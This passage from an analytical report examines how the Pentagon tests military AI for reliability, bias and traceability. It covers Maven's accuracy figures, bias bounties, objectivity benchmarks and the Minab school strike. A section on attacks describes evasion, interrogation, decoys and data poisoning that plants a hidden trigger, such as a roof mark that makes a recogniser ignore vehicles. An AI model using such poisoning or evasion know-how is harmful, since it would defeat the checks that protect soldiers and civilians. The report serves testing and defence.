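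The search also depends on the simulator. A failure caused by an unrealistic shadow may never happen outdoors, and a simulator that lacks dust will not reveal failures caused by dust. The guidebook notes that existing search tools assume testers have an accredited simulation. It also warns that tests may miss important failures unless they run the actual software on its intended processors.

Formal methods can cover more cases than testing because they use mathematical proof instead of samples. Engineers might try to prove that changing pixel brightness by up to 2% could never make the recogniser miss the tank in a particular picture. A successful proof covers every such change. But engineers can only prove things about changes they can describe mathematically, and nobody has a complete description of what a tank under a camouflage net can look like.

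Network size also limits what can be proved. The guidebook cites a tool, Neurify, that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons, orders of magnitude smaller than a large language model. Most proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but a drone's computer rounds numbers, often coarsely to save power.

An average can hide rare but severe errors, depending on how it is calculated. For example, suppose two models estimate the distance to a vehicle over 100 trials. One is always wrong by 10 metres. The other is wrong by one metre 99 times and by 500 metres once. The second model has the smaller average error, about six metres compared with ten, but its one large error could cause a shell to hit a village. Squaring the errors before averaging them, or comparing only the largest errors, reverses the ranking. Developers can train a model to limit its worst errors, though this usually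 worsens its average performance, and they need the military user to decide which errors are intolerable.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a recogniser succeeds with probability *R* on each trial, and the trials are independent. It will pass *n* trials without a failure with probability *R* to the power *n*. To show with 95% confidence that the success rate is at least *R*, testers need enough trials to bring that probability down to 5% or less:

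*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(*R*)

If the testers decide in advance to allow one failure, they need a longer test, because a poor system has more ways to pass.

| Success rate to be shown with 95% confidence | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, requires about ten times as much testing. A programme can make 29 passes over a hidden vehicle, and perhaps 299, but 2,995 would take years on most test ranges.

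The smallest possible test also often rejects good systems. A recogniser with a true recall of 95%, above the 90% required, would find all 29 vehicles only about 23% of the time. With 300 vehicles, the testers could allow up to 21 misses and still support the same claim, and this recogniser would pass about 95% of the time. Both tests protect the army equally well, so the main reason to pay for the larger one is to avoid rejecting a recogniser that works.

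Suppose a team plans 299 trials, has one failure, and then continues to 473 as though it had planned to all along. Under this combined rule, a recogniser with a true success rate of 99% would have a 7.6% chance of passing, instead of 5%. The 5% figure holds only if the team fixes the rule before it starts. Retraining the model after a failure is a bigger change, because the earlier successes then belong to a different version.

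### Correlated frames and untested conditions

If a recogniser finds a vehicle in one video frame, it will probably find it in the next, so the second frame adds little information. Suppose a drone records 30 frames a second and makes ten passes over armoured vehicles, keeping them in view for 30 seconds each time. It collects 9,000 frames, which would be more than enough to demonstrate 99.9% reliability only if the frames were independent.

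Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative:

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the total number of frames, *m* is the number of frames in each pass, and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same pass. The 9,000 frames are equivalent to about 11 independent observations if the correlation is 0.9, 20 if it is 0.5, and 99 if it is 0.1. A faster camera would hardly help, because the equivalent number of independent observations can never exceed the number of passes divided by the correlation. To get the equivalent of 299 independent observations at a correlation of 0.9, the team would need about 270 passes.

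Even separate passes may not be independent if they all involve the same three tanks on the same afternoon. It's often simplest to count each pass as one trial and record whether the analyst received a usable flag in time, which is also closer to what the unit needs to know.

More trials reduce uncertainty only for the conditions testers sampled. Suppose a team showed a 99% success rate over farmland and villages, but a tenth of missions took place over woods, where nobody had tested. The overall success rate could be anywhere between 89% and 99%, and doubling the test flights over farmland would not narrow that range. The National Academies consider it certain that deployed models will encounter conditions absent from their training data.

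The team can fly over woods, or exclude woods from the intended use until it has. The principle requires explicit uses to allow for the second option, although the exclusion protects people only if commanders respect it. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Air Force official Luke Cropsey gave another reason for narrow uses, arguing that operators with a good intuition of what the results should look like can check the system's work. Drift after fielding can still take a system outside the conditions in which it passed testing.

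### Attack as a test condition

Statistical tests assume that no one is choosing inputs to make the model fail, but an enemy will look for the inputs it handles worst and produce more of them. A weakness that occurs once in a million natural scenes may matter a great deal if anyone can reproduce it with paint. Reim (2020), in *US Air Force grapples with vexing problem of AI spoofing*, reported the Pentagon's concern that an enemy might make a model detect targets that do not exist or miss ones that do.

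The Department of Defense requires live-fire tests of AI-enabled systems to include four kinds of attack. Evasion means deceiving a model in use, for instance with camouflage or a misleading pattern. Data poisoning means tampering with the data used to train, validate or test it. Interrogation means querying a system to obtain information, and extraction means retrieving specific information or features. An enemy who learns how a recogniser responds could design better camouflage.

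Poisoning is particularly hard to detect from test scores. An attacker might alter training images so that the model ignores any vehicle with a certain mark on its roof. The model would perform normally on images without the mark, and an independent dataset would expose the problem only if it happened to include marked vehicles. Testers therefore need to examine where the training data came from as well as the test results.

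Decoys lower a recogniser's precision without changing its recall, because they reduce the base rate of real targets. Suppose an enemy places 100 inflatable tanks among 20 real ones, and the recogniser flags 95% of the real tanks and 60% of the decoys. It will produce 19 correct flags and 60 false ones, a precision of 24%, even if it never mistakes other objects, such as tractors, for tanks.

A claim about security therefore has to describe the attacker. For example, it might require the recogniser to identify 80% of vehicles disguised by a team that had two weeks and could query the model but not inspect its parameters. Passing that test wouldn't show how the recogniser performs against an enemy with more time or a stolen copy of the model, so testers have to repeat the exercise as attackers improve.

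### Accuracy figures for military recognition models

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program performed well with data from a sensor used to look for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The testers then gave it data from another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly above, and Simpson put its accuracy at "maybe about 25 percent".

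The better-known figure of 90% was the model's own confidence in its answers, and the comparison shows that the model was badly calibrated. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 90% confidence, about nine in ten are correct. An operator who relied on this model's confidence scores would have had no warning that it was failing on the new data.

Simpson attributed the failure to training on the wrong data. According to the same report, this is hard to fix because photographs of Chinese or Russian missiles are far harder to collect than photographs of pedestrians. The test is good evidence that a recogniser can fail abruptly outside its training conditions. It does not show which change caused the failure, because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, and an approximate percentage without a sample size cannot support a more precise conclusion.

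In an early trial in the Middle East in December 2017, Project Maven used software to analyse video from a small ScanEagle drone. According to a news report that Deep Blue Horizon (2017) reposted, the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time after a few days, and about 80% after just over a week and a handful of updates. The two figures therefore describe different versions of the software. If the developers used video from the same site to make the updates, the 80% figure also came from conditions for which they had already tuned the software.

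Maven's software also reached Somalia in December 2017, but special operators there found it useless and disconnected it, according to Lawfare. The journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a history of the project, said in Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026) that early models mistook trees for people and a cloud for a school bus.

In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson gave a more technical explanation, which was that the software judged each video frame separately, so its markings flickered on and off, and that it also picked up everything in view. Software that scored 80% per frame could still flicker this way. At 30 frames a second, the box around a vehicle would be missing from about six frames every second, even though the software would find nearly every vehicle at some point.

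The operators later came to accept some of the models. Manson describes one that spotted a person hiding in bushes before any human did, and another that quickly noticed a farmer near an intended target. The human observers took about 40 seconds to see the farmer. These incidents show that the software could help, but not how often it did, because people remember and retell the successes.

In later tests with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven had not necessarily got worse since 2017, because the objects, images and definition of "correct" may all have differed. The human figure is more useful because it sets a standard that the software has to beat or help people exceed. None of these percentages measures how many false alarms an analyst would have to check.

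The National Academies reported in 2023 that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for integrating and testing AI in its major programmes. The few examples the Academies knew of, including Maven, were added to programmes already in the field, outside the traditional acquisition process.

The 2021 recogniser and the Maven of 2017 are too old to be a fair guide to the models of 2026. According to Manson, every US combatant command was using Maven Smart System, the platform that grew out of the project, by April 2026. But few newer results for recognition models are public. In Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions*, the president of Shield AI said that munitions assisted by the company's software hit their targets at a rate of 75% or higher in real conflicts. This figure comes from the manufacturer and measures hits, which also depend on the weapon,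 its guidance and the enemy's defences.

In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that Maven's introduction in Somalia had reduced civilian harm, and reported an increase. The increase doesn't establish how accurate Maven's models were, because the number of strikes they assisted remains classified and civilian harm also depends on how many strikes commanders order and under what rules. It does count against confident claims that the models made strikes safer.

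One of Shabibi's cases shows that a recognition score can fail to measure the result that matters. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopter fire killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The detection would have counted as a success in a test of recall, because the model found a vehicle that was there.

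## Equitable: finding and limiting unintended bias

The equitable principle commits the Pentagon to taking deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias in its AI. The 2019 proposal covered only bias that would inadvertently harm people, so testers would have had to trace each skewed result to its effect on someone. The adopted wording lets testers stop once they have found a skewed result. This makes testing simpler, but someone still has to assess who would be harmed, because a gap of one percentage point might lead to needless arrests in one use and do no harm in another.

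The Defense Innovation Board chose not to call the principle "fairness" because armed forces try to make their fights unfair, partly to deter enemies from starting them. It thought the principle might matter more outside combat, where biased AI could harm the department's own people. A model trained on old promotion records, for example, might keep favouring the same kinds of officer. The Board also wanted service members to have a way to dispute such a tool's conclusions about them, which measuring the model cannot provide.

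### Four meanings of bias

Statistical bias is error that is consistently in one direction. A model that places every vehicle 10 metres too close has this bias, and engineers may be able to correct it by adding 10 metres to each distance estimate.

Testers of the equitable principle mostly look for uneven error, which means that a system makes more mistakes about some groups than others. A system can have uneven error without any overall statistical bias. For example, if it places vehicles 10 metres too close in one district and 10 metres too far away in another, its average error could be zero.

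Armed forces also discriminate deliberately between combatants and civilians. The Board noted that "not all bias is bad", and wanted systems that were better at targeting certain enemy combatants and minimised harm to civilians. The principle allows this bias because it is intended, but it may have unintended side effects. Engineers who make the recogniser more sensitive to tanks under trees may also make it flag more tractors in villages where farmers park in the shade.

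Political slant is a language model's tendency to favour one side's views. Developers can introduce it on purpose, but a model can also absorb it from its training text. Lawfare notes that a model's output reflects how often views appear in the data, not how accurate they are. Leaving a model untuned therefore does not make it neutral. The Board held that no AI system is value-neutral, because people choose its data, its measures of success and its uses.

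### Groups, gaps and sample sizes

To test whether a system makes more errors for some groups than others, a team measures recall and false alarms in each group and compares the differences with the largest gap it has agreed to tolerate. It needs to choose the groups before seeing the results. Sensible choices are groups with few training examples and groups that a mistake would harm most.

The team also has to decide which rates should be equal, because it usually cannot equalise all of them. Suppose the recogniser has a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1% in two districts. Armoured vehicles make up one object in 100 in the first district and one in 1,000 in the second. A tractor driver runs the same risk of a false flag in both districts, but 49% of flags are correct in the first and only 8.7% in the second, so a patrol that responds to every flag there will mostly stop innocent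 people.

Comparing two groups takes many more cases than checking one group against a minimum. A common formula for the number of independent cases needed in each group is:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true rates in the two groups. The constant 7.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real gap (80% power) and a 5% chance of reporting a gap when there is none. For recalls of 0.90 and 0.85, the bracket is 0.2175 and the squared gap is 0.0025, so the team needs about 680 armoured vehicles in each group.

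| Rates to tell apart | Independent cases per group |
|---|---|
| Recall of 90% and 80% | About 200 |
| Recall of 90% and 85% | About 680 |
| Recall of 90% and 88% | About 3,800 |
| False-alarm rates of 1% and 2% | About 2,300 |

A team with 100 vehicles per group would detect the five-point gap about 19% of the time. It would usually report no significant difference, which a reader could mistake for evidence of equal treatment. To claim that the gap is tolerable, the team has to show that every plausible gap is within the limit. If the true recalls are 90% and 88%, the team needs about 1,340 vehicles per group for an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the gap is under five points.

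Comparing many groups can make an unbiased system look biased. If a recogniser's true detection rate is 90% for vehicles in each of 12 groups, and the team tests 100 vehicles per group, the best and worst scores will differ by nearly ten points on average through chance alone. A rule limiting that gap would therefore fail a system that performs equally well on every group, unless the rule allowed for chance.

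### The recogniser in two districts

These invented results show how an average can conceal the people most affected:

| | Plains | Hills |
|---|---|---|
| Armoured vehicles found | 92% | 91% |
| Passenger vehicles wrongly flagged | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Goods vehicles wrongly flagged | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Farm machinery wrongly flagged | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| All civilian vehicles wrongly flagged | 0.8% | 1.3% |

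The last row assumes that 60% of civilian vehicles are passenger vehicles, 30% are goods vehicles and 10% are farm machinery. The overall gap between the two districts is half a percentage point, within the one-point limit in the sample equitable claim, but the gap for farm machinery is 4.5 points. The hill farmers might use tracked tractors, which look more like armoured vehicles from above, while the training images showed mostly wheeled ones.

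About 280 farm machines in each district would be enough to detect a gap this large. The full programme would require far more testing. Four districts and three types of armoured vehicle make 12 combinations, and 680 passes over each would total 8,160 passes, or 816 hours of flying at ten passes an hour.

A balanced design reduces the number of passes needed. The team could make 680 passes in each district, divided evenly among the vehicle types, and use the same 2,720 passes to compare both districts and types. But each combination of district and type would get only about 227 passes, so the team could miss a moderate problem with one type of vehicle in one district. It makes sense to add flights for the combinations that worry people most, such as civilian look-alikes in places with few training images.

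If the team confirms the problem with hill tractors, it can collect more images of them, warn the analysts or exclude the hills from the intended use. Raising the recogniser's threshold in the hills would reduce false flags but also make it miss more armoured vehicles, which shifts some of the risk from farmers to soldiers. Making the recogniser worse on the plains would also close the gap between the two areas, but it wouldn't help anyone. A claim that the system is equitable therefore needs a maximum error rate for every group as well as a limit on the gap.

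### The bias bounty and the medical red-teaming

Language models are easier to test in one respect, because a tester can change a single detail and leave everything else the same. For example, two personnel files might differ only in the officer's sex. If the model consistently recommends one officer for promotion and not the other over repeated trials, the officer's sex probably affected the recommendation.

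In early 2024 CDAO paid members of the public to look for bias in an open-source chatbot. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024), two software firms, ConductorAI and Bugcrowd, ran the exercise from 29 January to 27 February, with $24,000 in prizes. Participants had to find bias involving legally protected groups, such as those defined by race, sex or religion.

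*Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*, by the first-place winner, who writes as securingdev, describes how the contest worked. The first 35 people to submit five valid findings qualified for a second round, which carried the prize money. Contestants entered imaginary but plausible military tasks, such as choosing people from a roster for officer training, and reported biased answers. The winner submitted 150 findings. The model discriminated against pregnant women, tended to assume that senior officers were men, and gave women personnel work and men software work. For a medical research project, it favoured young men even though the prompt asked for a diverse group.

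In one test, the model picked the same three people out of five ten times in a row. This rules out random choice, but a model choosing on merit would also be consistent. To show bias, a tester has to change a protected characteristic and see the choice change. The winner moved towards this method by holding most factors constant and varying one at a time.

The organisers and participants often disagreed about what counted as bias. Reviewers rejected some findings because the model had hedged with words such as "might" or "likely", including some in which it described women as likely to be caretakers at home. They rejected others after consulting the client, without explaining why. The organisers had no agreed scheme for classifying findings and changed some rules before the second round. So although they had a definition based on protected groups, they had to decide during the test how to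 apply it. This account comes from one successful participant, and results from a 2024 chatbot don't show how biased the models the Pentagon buys now are.

CDAO then ran a larger exercise with medical staff and the non-profit Humane Intelligence. More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts volunteered, according to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases’* (2025). They tested three popular language models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice through a chatbot. The organisers hid the models' names and had participants use fictional cases instead of patient records. Participants reported more than 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases, and a Pentagon spokesperson said these included demographic bias that could affect military healthcare.

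The department did not disclose which groups the models treated worse, how many of the 800 findings concerned bias, or the total number of prompts. If each of 200 participants had entered 40 prompts, 800 findings would mean a problem in one prompt out of 10. With 400 prompts each, it would be one in 100. As with adversarial search, the findings can show that a bias exists but not how common it is in ordinary use.

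CDAO planned to turn the findings into benchmark datasets, fixed sets of cases for comparing future products. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* gives a civilian example. Its 415 items each combine a clinical note, the patient's own account and a question about matters such as risk, urgency or treatment. Researchers can alter the patient's identity or way of speaking and compare the model's answers. Physicians chose many of the items because they were likely to expose unequal treatment, so models probably fail more often on these items than they would in a typical clinic.

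### Equity in the testing guidance

The Department of Defense did not include the principle consistently in its later guidance. Its 2025 guidebook for developmental testers summarises the goals of responsible AI as systems that are safe, secure, effective, governable, accountable, traceable and reliable, but leaves equity out of that summary.

This omission from the summary did not repeal the principle. The department drew the list from seven policies with different terminology, and the 2020 principles are listed first in the table of those policies. The guidebook also calls for testers to help find gaps in the training data, a common cause of uneven error. But no section title in its table of contents mentions equity or bias, and a tester could work through the summary list without comparing any groups. Operational testers' own manual still requires them to evaluate all five principles.

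### The objectivity benchmarks of 2026

In its AI strategy of 9 January, the Department of War (2026) rejected diversity, equity and inclusion and banned models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with truthful answers. Secretary Pete Hegseth gave CDAO 90 days, until 9 April, to establish benchmarks for "model objectivity", which would be a primary criterion for buying models but which he did not define.

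The Pentagon appears not to have published such a benchmark by early December 2026, though it may have one for internal use. In early 2026 it joined the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in seeking an "evaluation harness", which ExecutiveGov described as a tool that connects to AI models and measures them against benchmarks. A harness can run an objectivity test, but someone first has to write the questions and decide which answers are objective. The Pentagon has since rebranded CDAO as the Super Intelligence Office. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that experts urged it to share as much with the public as CDAO did.

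White House rules for buying language models are more specific. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, budget director Vought (2025) set out two requirements. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be nonpartisan and developers not to deliberately build in political judgements, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The rules exempt national security systems but encourage agencies to apply the requirements to those systems where practicable.

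Vendors must supply documents such as a usage policy and a summary of the model's training, risks or test scores. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests, including tests that use paired political prompts. For example, a tester might ask a model for the best case for raising the defence budget, then the best case for cutting it, and compare the answers for length, hedging and refusals. This can reveal uneven treatment, but treating both sides equally is not always truthful, because the evidence may favour one of them.

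On 20 October 2026 the Pentagon issued templates for putting these requirements into its contracts. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that compliance is mandatory, but buyers may adapt the wording to the context and risk of each purchase. The templates specify what vendors must document rather than a score that a model must reach.

People disagree about which models are biased. Reason's *Pentagon Awards up to $200 Million to AI Companies* objected to ideological bias in the models of the Pentagon's suppliers, especially those of Anthropic and xAI, but Defense One's opinion article *Pentagon leaders called Claude AI 'woke.' Tests show otherwise* (2026) defended Anthropic's model as rigorously neutral. A published benchmark would let both sides examine the same questions and scoring.

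Writing one for military use would be difficult. A critic quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader* agreed that the armed forces need factual accuracy, but asked what objectivity means in a judgement about an enemy's intentions or a list of targeting priorities. Such questions often have no known correct answer at the time of testing. In August 2026, four civil-society groups, including the privacy organisation EPIC (2026), made a related complaint that the "unbiased AI" requirements for civilian contracts were ill-defined.

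### Objectivity as a successor to equity

Objectivity has arguably taken equity's place. Hegseth rejected DEI and ordered the objectivity benchmarks in the same paragraph, under a heading about clarifying responsible AI, and told CDAO to bring existing AI policy into line. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* described the strategy as treating responsible AI and ethical considerations as obstacles to remove. As a primary buying criterion, objectivity also has more force than equity, a principle with no threshold. Both concern unwanted skew, and testers can use paired prompts to check for either.

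But the Pentagon has not withdrawn the equitable principle. In October 2026 GAO still described responsible AI as how the department implements its ethical principles. Vought also referred agencies with national security systems to the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI, which rests on those principles. The 2020 principle is also narrower than the "equity" in DEI, since it commits the department to steps against unintended bias and sets no goals for representation.

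The two ideas also cover different systems. The strategy defines the problem in terms of answers to user prompts, so it has little to do with a recogniser that flags too many hill tractors. The ideas could even conflict if a developer retrained the bounty's chatbot to stop favouring young men. This would be a deliberate step against bias, but an official might call it ideological tuning. The strategy bans only tuning that interferes with truthful answers, so it could allow the correction, but a cautious supplier might avoid it anyway.

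Objectivity is therefore better understood as a separate requirement for language models. Equity is more at risk from neglect than from repeal, especially since the office overseeing responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

Programmes could keep some of the protection against unintended bias by testing every district under the reliable principle. If the minimum recall were 85% in every district, a recogniser that found only 70% of vehicles in the hills would fail. One that found 99% on the plains and 86% in the hills would still pass, and only an equitable claim would require the team to explain or reduce that difference.

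## Traceable: knowing how a system was built and what it did

A team that finds too many false detections over the hills can explain them only if it knows how the recogniser was built. Under the traceable principle, relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of a system, and auditors should be able to examine how developers built it. The appropriate understanding depends on the person's job. A tester may need to know how many training images came from woodland, while an analyst needs to know that the recogniser was not designed for snow.

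The principle groups together three different kinds of information. Build records describe the data and methods behind a model. An explanation gives the reason for a single output, such as why the recogniser flagged a particular tractor. A log records what happened in use, including what the system displayed and how the analyst responded. A contractor could document every training image and still leave no way to find out what an analyst saw on a given day.

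### Data cards and model cards

A data card describes a dataset. The Department of Defense defines it as covering where the data came from, how people collected and labelled them, their intended use, and any decisions that affect the model's performance. A model card is a short document that accompanies a trained model and gives its intended use, its results on benchmark tests under various conditions, and how those tests worked. In one part of its manual, the department requires both cards in a programme's test strategy, but in another it asks for them only "as necessary".

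The recogniser's data card might list 40,000 images, all taken between May and September, 4% showing woods. Its model card might report a recall of 95% from 500 metres and 91% from 1,000, with no figure for 1,500. Testers would look for these gaps and fly tests at 1,500 metres, in November and over woods. They would also avoid the places where the developers took their pictures. The department asks for test plans that describe how the training data relate to the test data, including differences in origin and in coverage of the expected conditions.

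When the team concentrates its tests on weak spots, it has to weight the results to reflect actual missions. Suppose a quarter of missions take place over woods, but the team makes 150 of its 300 passes there because it has little training data for woods. If the recogniser finds 80% of vehicles in the woods and 95% elsewhere, its raw score is 87.5%, below the 90% in the sample reliable claim. Weighting the two results by their share of missions gives 91.25%. The report should also include the 80%, since that figure matters most to a unit stationed in a forest.

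Developers write the cards, so a card may be wrong or leave out something they didn't think to record, such as whether the ground was wet. Testers can check some entries if they have the dataset. For example, if a card lists a labelling error rate below 2%, finding no mistakes in a random sample of 149 labels would support that figure with 95% confidence.

### What a contract has to secure

The Department of Defense wants test organisations to help the programme manager write the contract so that testers get the material on which the cards are based. The department lists the training and validation datasets, the model's architecture and trained parameters, and the training methods, including the settings used. It also lists access to the developer's computing environment and to safety documentation.

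Testers who have the training data can check it for overlap with the independent test dataset and signs of poisoning. If they also have the parameters, they can run the exact model on their own computers as often as they like, and calculate which changes to an image would fool it instead of guessing. If they know the training methods, they can retrain the model to see how much results vary between training runs.

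The buyer should ask for all this before signing, while it can still choose another supplier. The contract also has to specify how long the supplier must keep the material, because an investigator may need a model version that went out of service years earlier.

The vendor of a commercial language model may provide none of this information. Customers often use the model through an interface that accepts prompts and returns answers, while the model stays on the vendor's computers. Vendors treat parameters and training data as trade secrets, so a tester can measure the answers but cannot rule out that the test questions were in the training data. Sending an independent test dataset through the interface also gives the vendor a chance to see it. The vendor may change the model or its hidden instructions without changing the product's name, so answers from March and June may come from different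 systems.

A buyer can negotiate for a fixed version, advance notice of changes, a copy on a government network, or an inspection by an outside auditor. The first three help testers support claims about how one version behaves, but reveal little about how the vendor built it. The access provisions in the Pentagon's operational test manual do not formally cover these models, and the Pentagon's developmental guidebook leaves generative AI to future editions.

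### Explanations as evidence

Having a model's parameters is not enough to understand it. Testers can use several methods to try to explain individual outputs. A common one for images is a heat map, which colours the pixels that most affected the score. If the map highlights the track marks behind a tank but not the tank itself, the recogniser may have learned to look for track marks. The heat map only suggests this explanation, but testers can get evidence for or against it by showing the recogniser track marks without tanks and tanks without track marks.

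Heat maps can also mislead, and different methods may produce different maps for the same image. One check is to scramble the model's parameters, which destroys what it learned. If the heat map hardly changes, the original map mostly traced outlines in the picture. Some widely used methods have failed this check. Even a sound method applied to 50 images cannot show that the model has no other faults.

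A language model can explain its answer fluently, but the explanation is another output and may not describe what produced the answer. If a model favors an officer because he is male, its explanation may cite his leadership instead. Testing the model on pairs of personnel files that differ only in the officer's gender gives much better evidence of bias.

Testers can separately measure whether explanations help people. The Department of Defense has operational testers evaluate how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions, including when it leaves its expected limits. Suppose analysts without heat maps accept 90% of correct flags and 15% of false ones, while analysts with heat maps accept 97% and 25%. If there are two false flags for every correct one, the share of accepted flags that are false rises from 25% to 34%. The maps made the analysts more trusting but no better at judging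 flags, though the analysts might well like having them.

### Decision logs

A useful log for the recogniser would hold the video with its time and place, the model version and settings, the flags and scores on the analyst's screen, and the analyst's decision. It needs to show what the analyst saw because the software may have calculated a low confidence score without displaying it. Engineers can usually reproduce a recogniser's output from the stored video and the exact model version. But many language models choose their words partly at random, so their logs have to include the answer itself.

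Under the sample traceable claim, an auditor had to recover the records for at least 99% of 200 randomly chosen flags, which allows two failures. A system that lost 3% of its records would still pass about 6% of the time. The audit also samples only flags. When the recogniser misses a tank, it produces no flag, so investigators can study misses only if someone has kept the unflagged video.

### The strike on the school in Minab

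On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The attack killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Other published counts range from about 150 to 180.

The physical evidence points to the United States. Just Security describes missile fragments consistent with a Tomahawk cruise missile and video of a Tomahawk hitting the naval base next door on the same date, and identifies no other country in the war with Tomahawks. In March, Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) cited an unnamed US official who said a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault. President Trump has not accepted this, saying "I don't think it was us" in remarks The Philadelphia Inquirer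 (2026) carried in July.

The school building was once part of the base, which Iran's Revolutionary Guard navy uses. A fence had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016, according to a visual investigation by The New York Times (2026). Air Force Times noted that the school had its own website. But press reports summarised by Gizmodo said the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the building a target and passed that label to Central Command, which runs US operations in the region. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019. The Decoder reports that the analyst entered them in a digital tool with no link to the official target database, and that nobody updated the database in later reviews.

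US forces used the Maven Smart System in the campaign, which hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that this platform, built by the software company Palantir, is only part of the Maven programme, which also includes target-recognition models. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a Pentagon official who said that in Iran the platform merged radar, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, matched targets with US units and suggested how to attack them. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used Maven to identify the school as a target, but the public still does not know the answer.

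Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former military officials and others familiar with the campaign, who thought the compound had probably been on a target list that humans had compiled over decades. Reviewers would have rechecked it in the last day or two before the strike and could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. On this view, more automation might have saved the school. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, grouped the Minab strike with two earlier US strikes in Afghanistan, which hit a medical facility in 2015 and misidentified civilians in 2021.

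The other account partly blames Maven. In September, Bloomberg reported on an unreleased Pentagon review, citing officials involved in it. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article openly hostile to the administration, relays the details. Staff had used Maven to reduce target preparation from hours to minutes. The Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90%, and no civilian-harm official had reviewed the site. Some Central Command personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026) also lists reliance on AI-assisted targeting among the review's findings.

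Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It later upgraded Maven to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers had missed. The upgrade shows that Palantir thought such a check was feasible and worthwhile, but it is not an admission that the lack of one caused the strike.

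Both accounts start from an old label that people failed to correct, so they agree on more than their headlines suggest. They differ over whether Maven made the failure more likely, by speeding up the work or by giving staff false confidence. The September account probably rests on better information, because investigators had six more months, but outsiders cannot check it against the review. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) attributes a stronger claim to Bloomberg, that Maven recommended the school as a target. Erfan's much fuller account of the same investigation does not include that claim.

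Iranian state broadcaster PressTV blames AI-driven targeting, old intelligence and inadequate human oversight (*How US-Israeli war machine used AI and flawed intelligence*, 2026). A UN fact-finding mission rejected the possibility that missiles meant for the base had hit the school by accident. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of "launching an indiscriminate attack" (quoted in Anzalone, *UN Report*, 2026). Rejecting an accident does not contradict the reports of an outdated label, because the attackers could have aimed at the school after mistaking it for a military building. The mission cannot bring criminal cases (CNA, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026).

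### The records an investigator would need

Logs could settle much of the argument over Maven. The table sets out the main records and what the public knows about each.

| Record | What it would settle | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Source and date of the target label and images | Who classified the building, and on how old a basis | Press reports of an outdated label and seven-year-old images |
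| Model and software versions | Which models ran that day, and whether any checked the age of intelligence | Conflicting reports about the models, and no version numbers |
| Output shown | Whether Maven proposed the school, ranked it or displayed a warning | No screen records; unnamed officials say Maven did not flag the intelligence |
| Action taken | Who reviewed and approved the target, when, and for how long | General descriptions of hurried work, without names or times |

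It is unclear even which language model Maven used, and reports differ on what the model did. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas Albergotti describes Claude as scanning and summarising documents. Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk’s Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes* reports, citing a government legal brief, that the Pentagon uses Grok in Project Maven for operations against Iran. None of these reports establishes that a language model handled any information about Minab.

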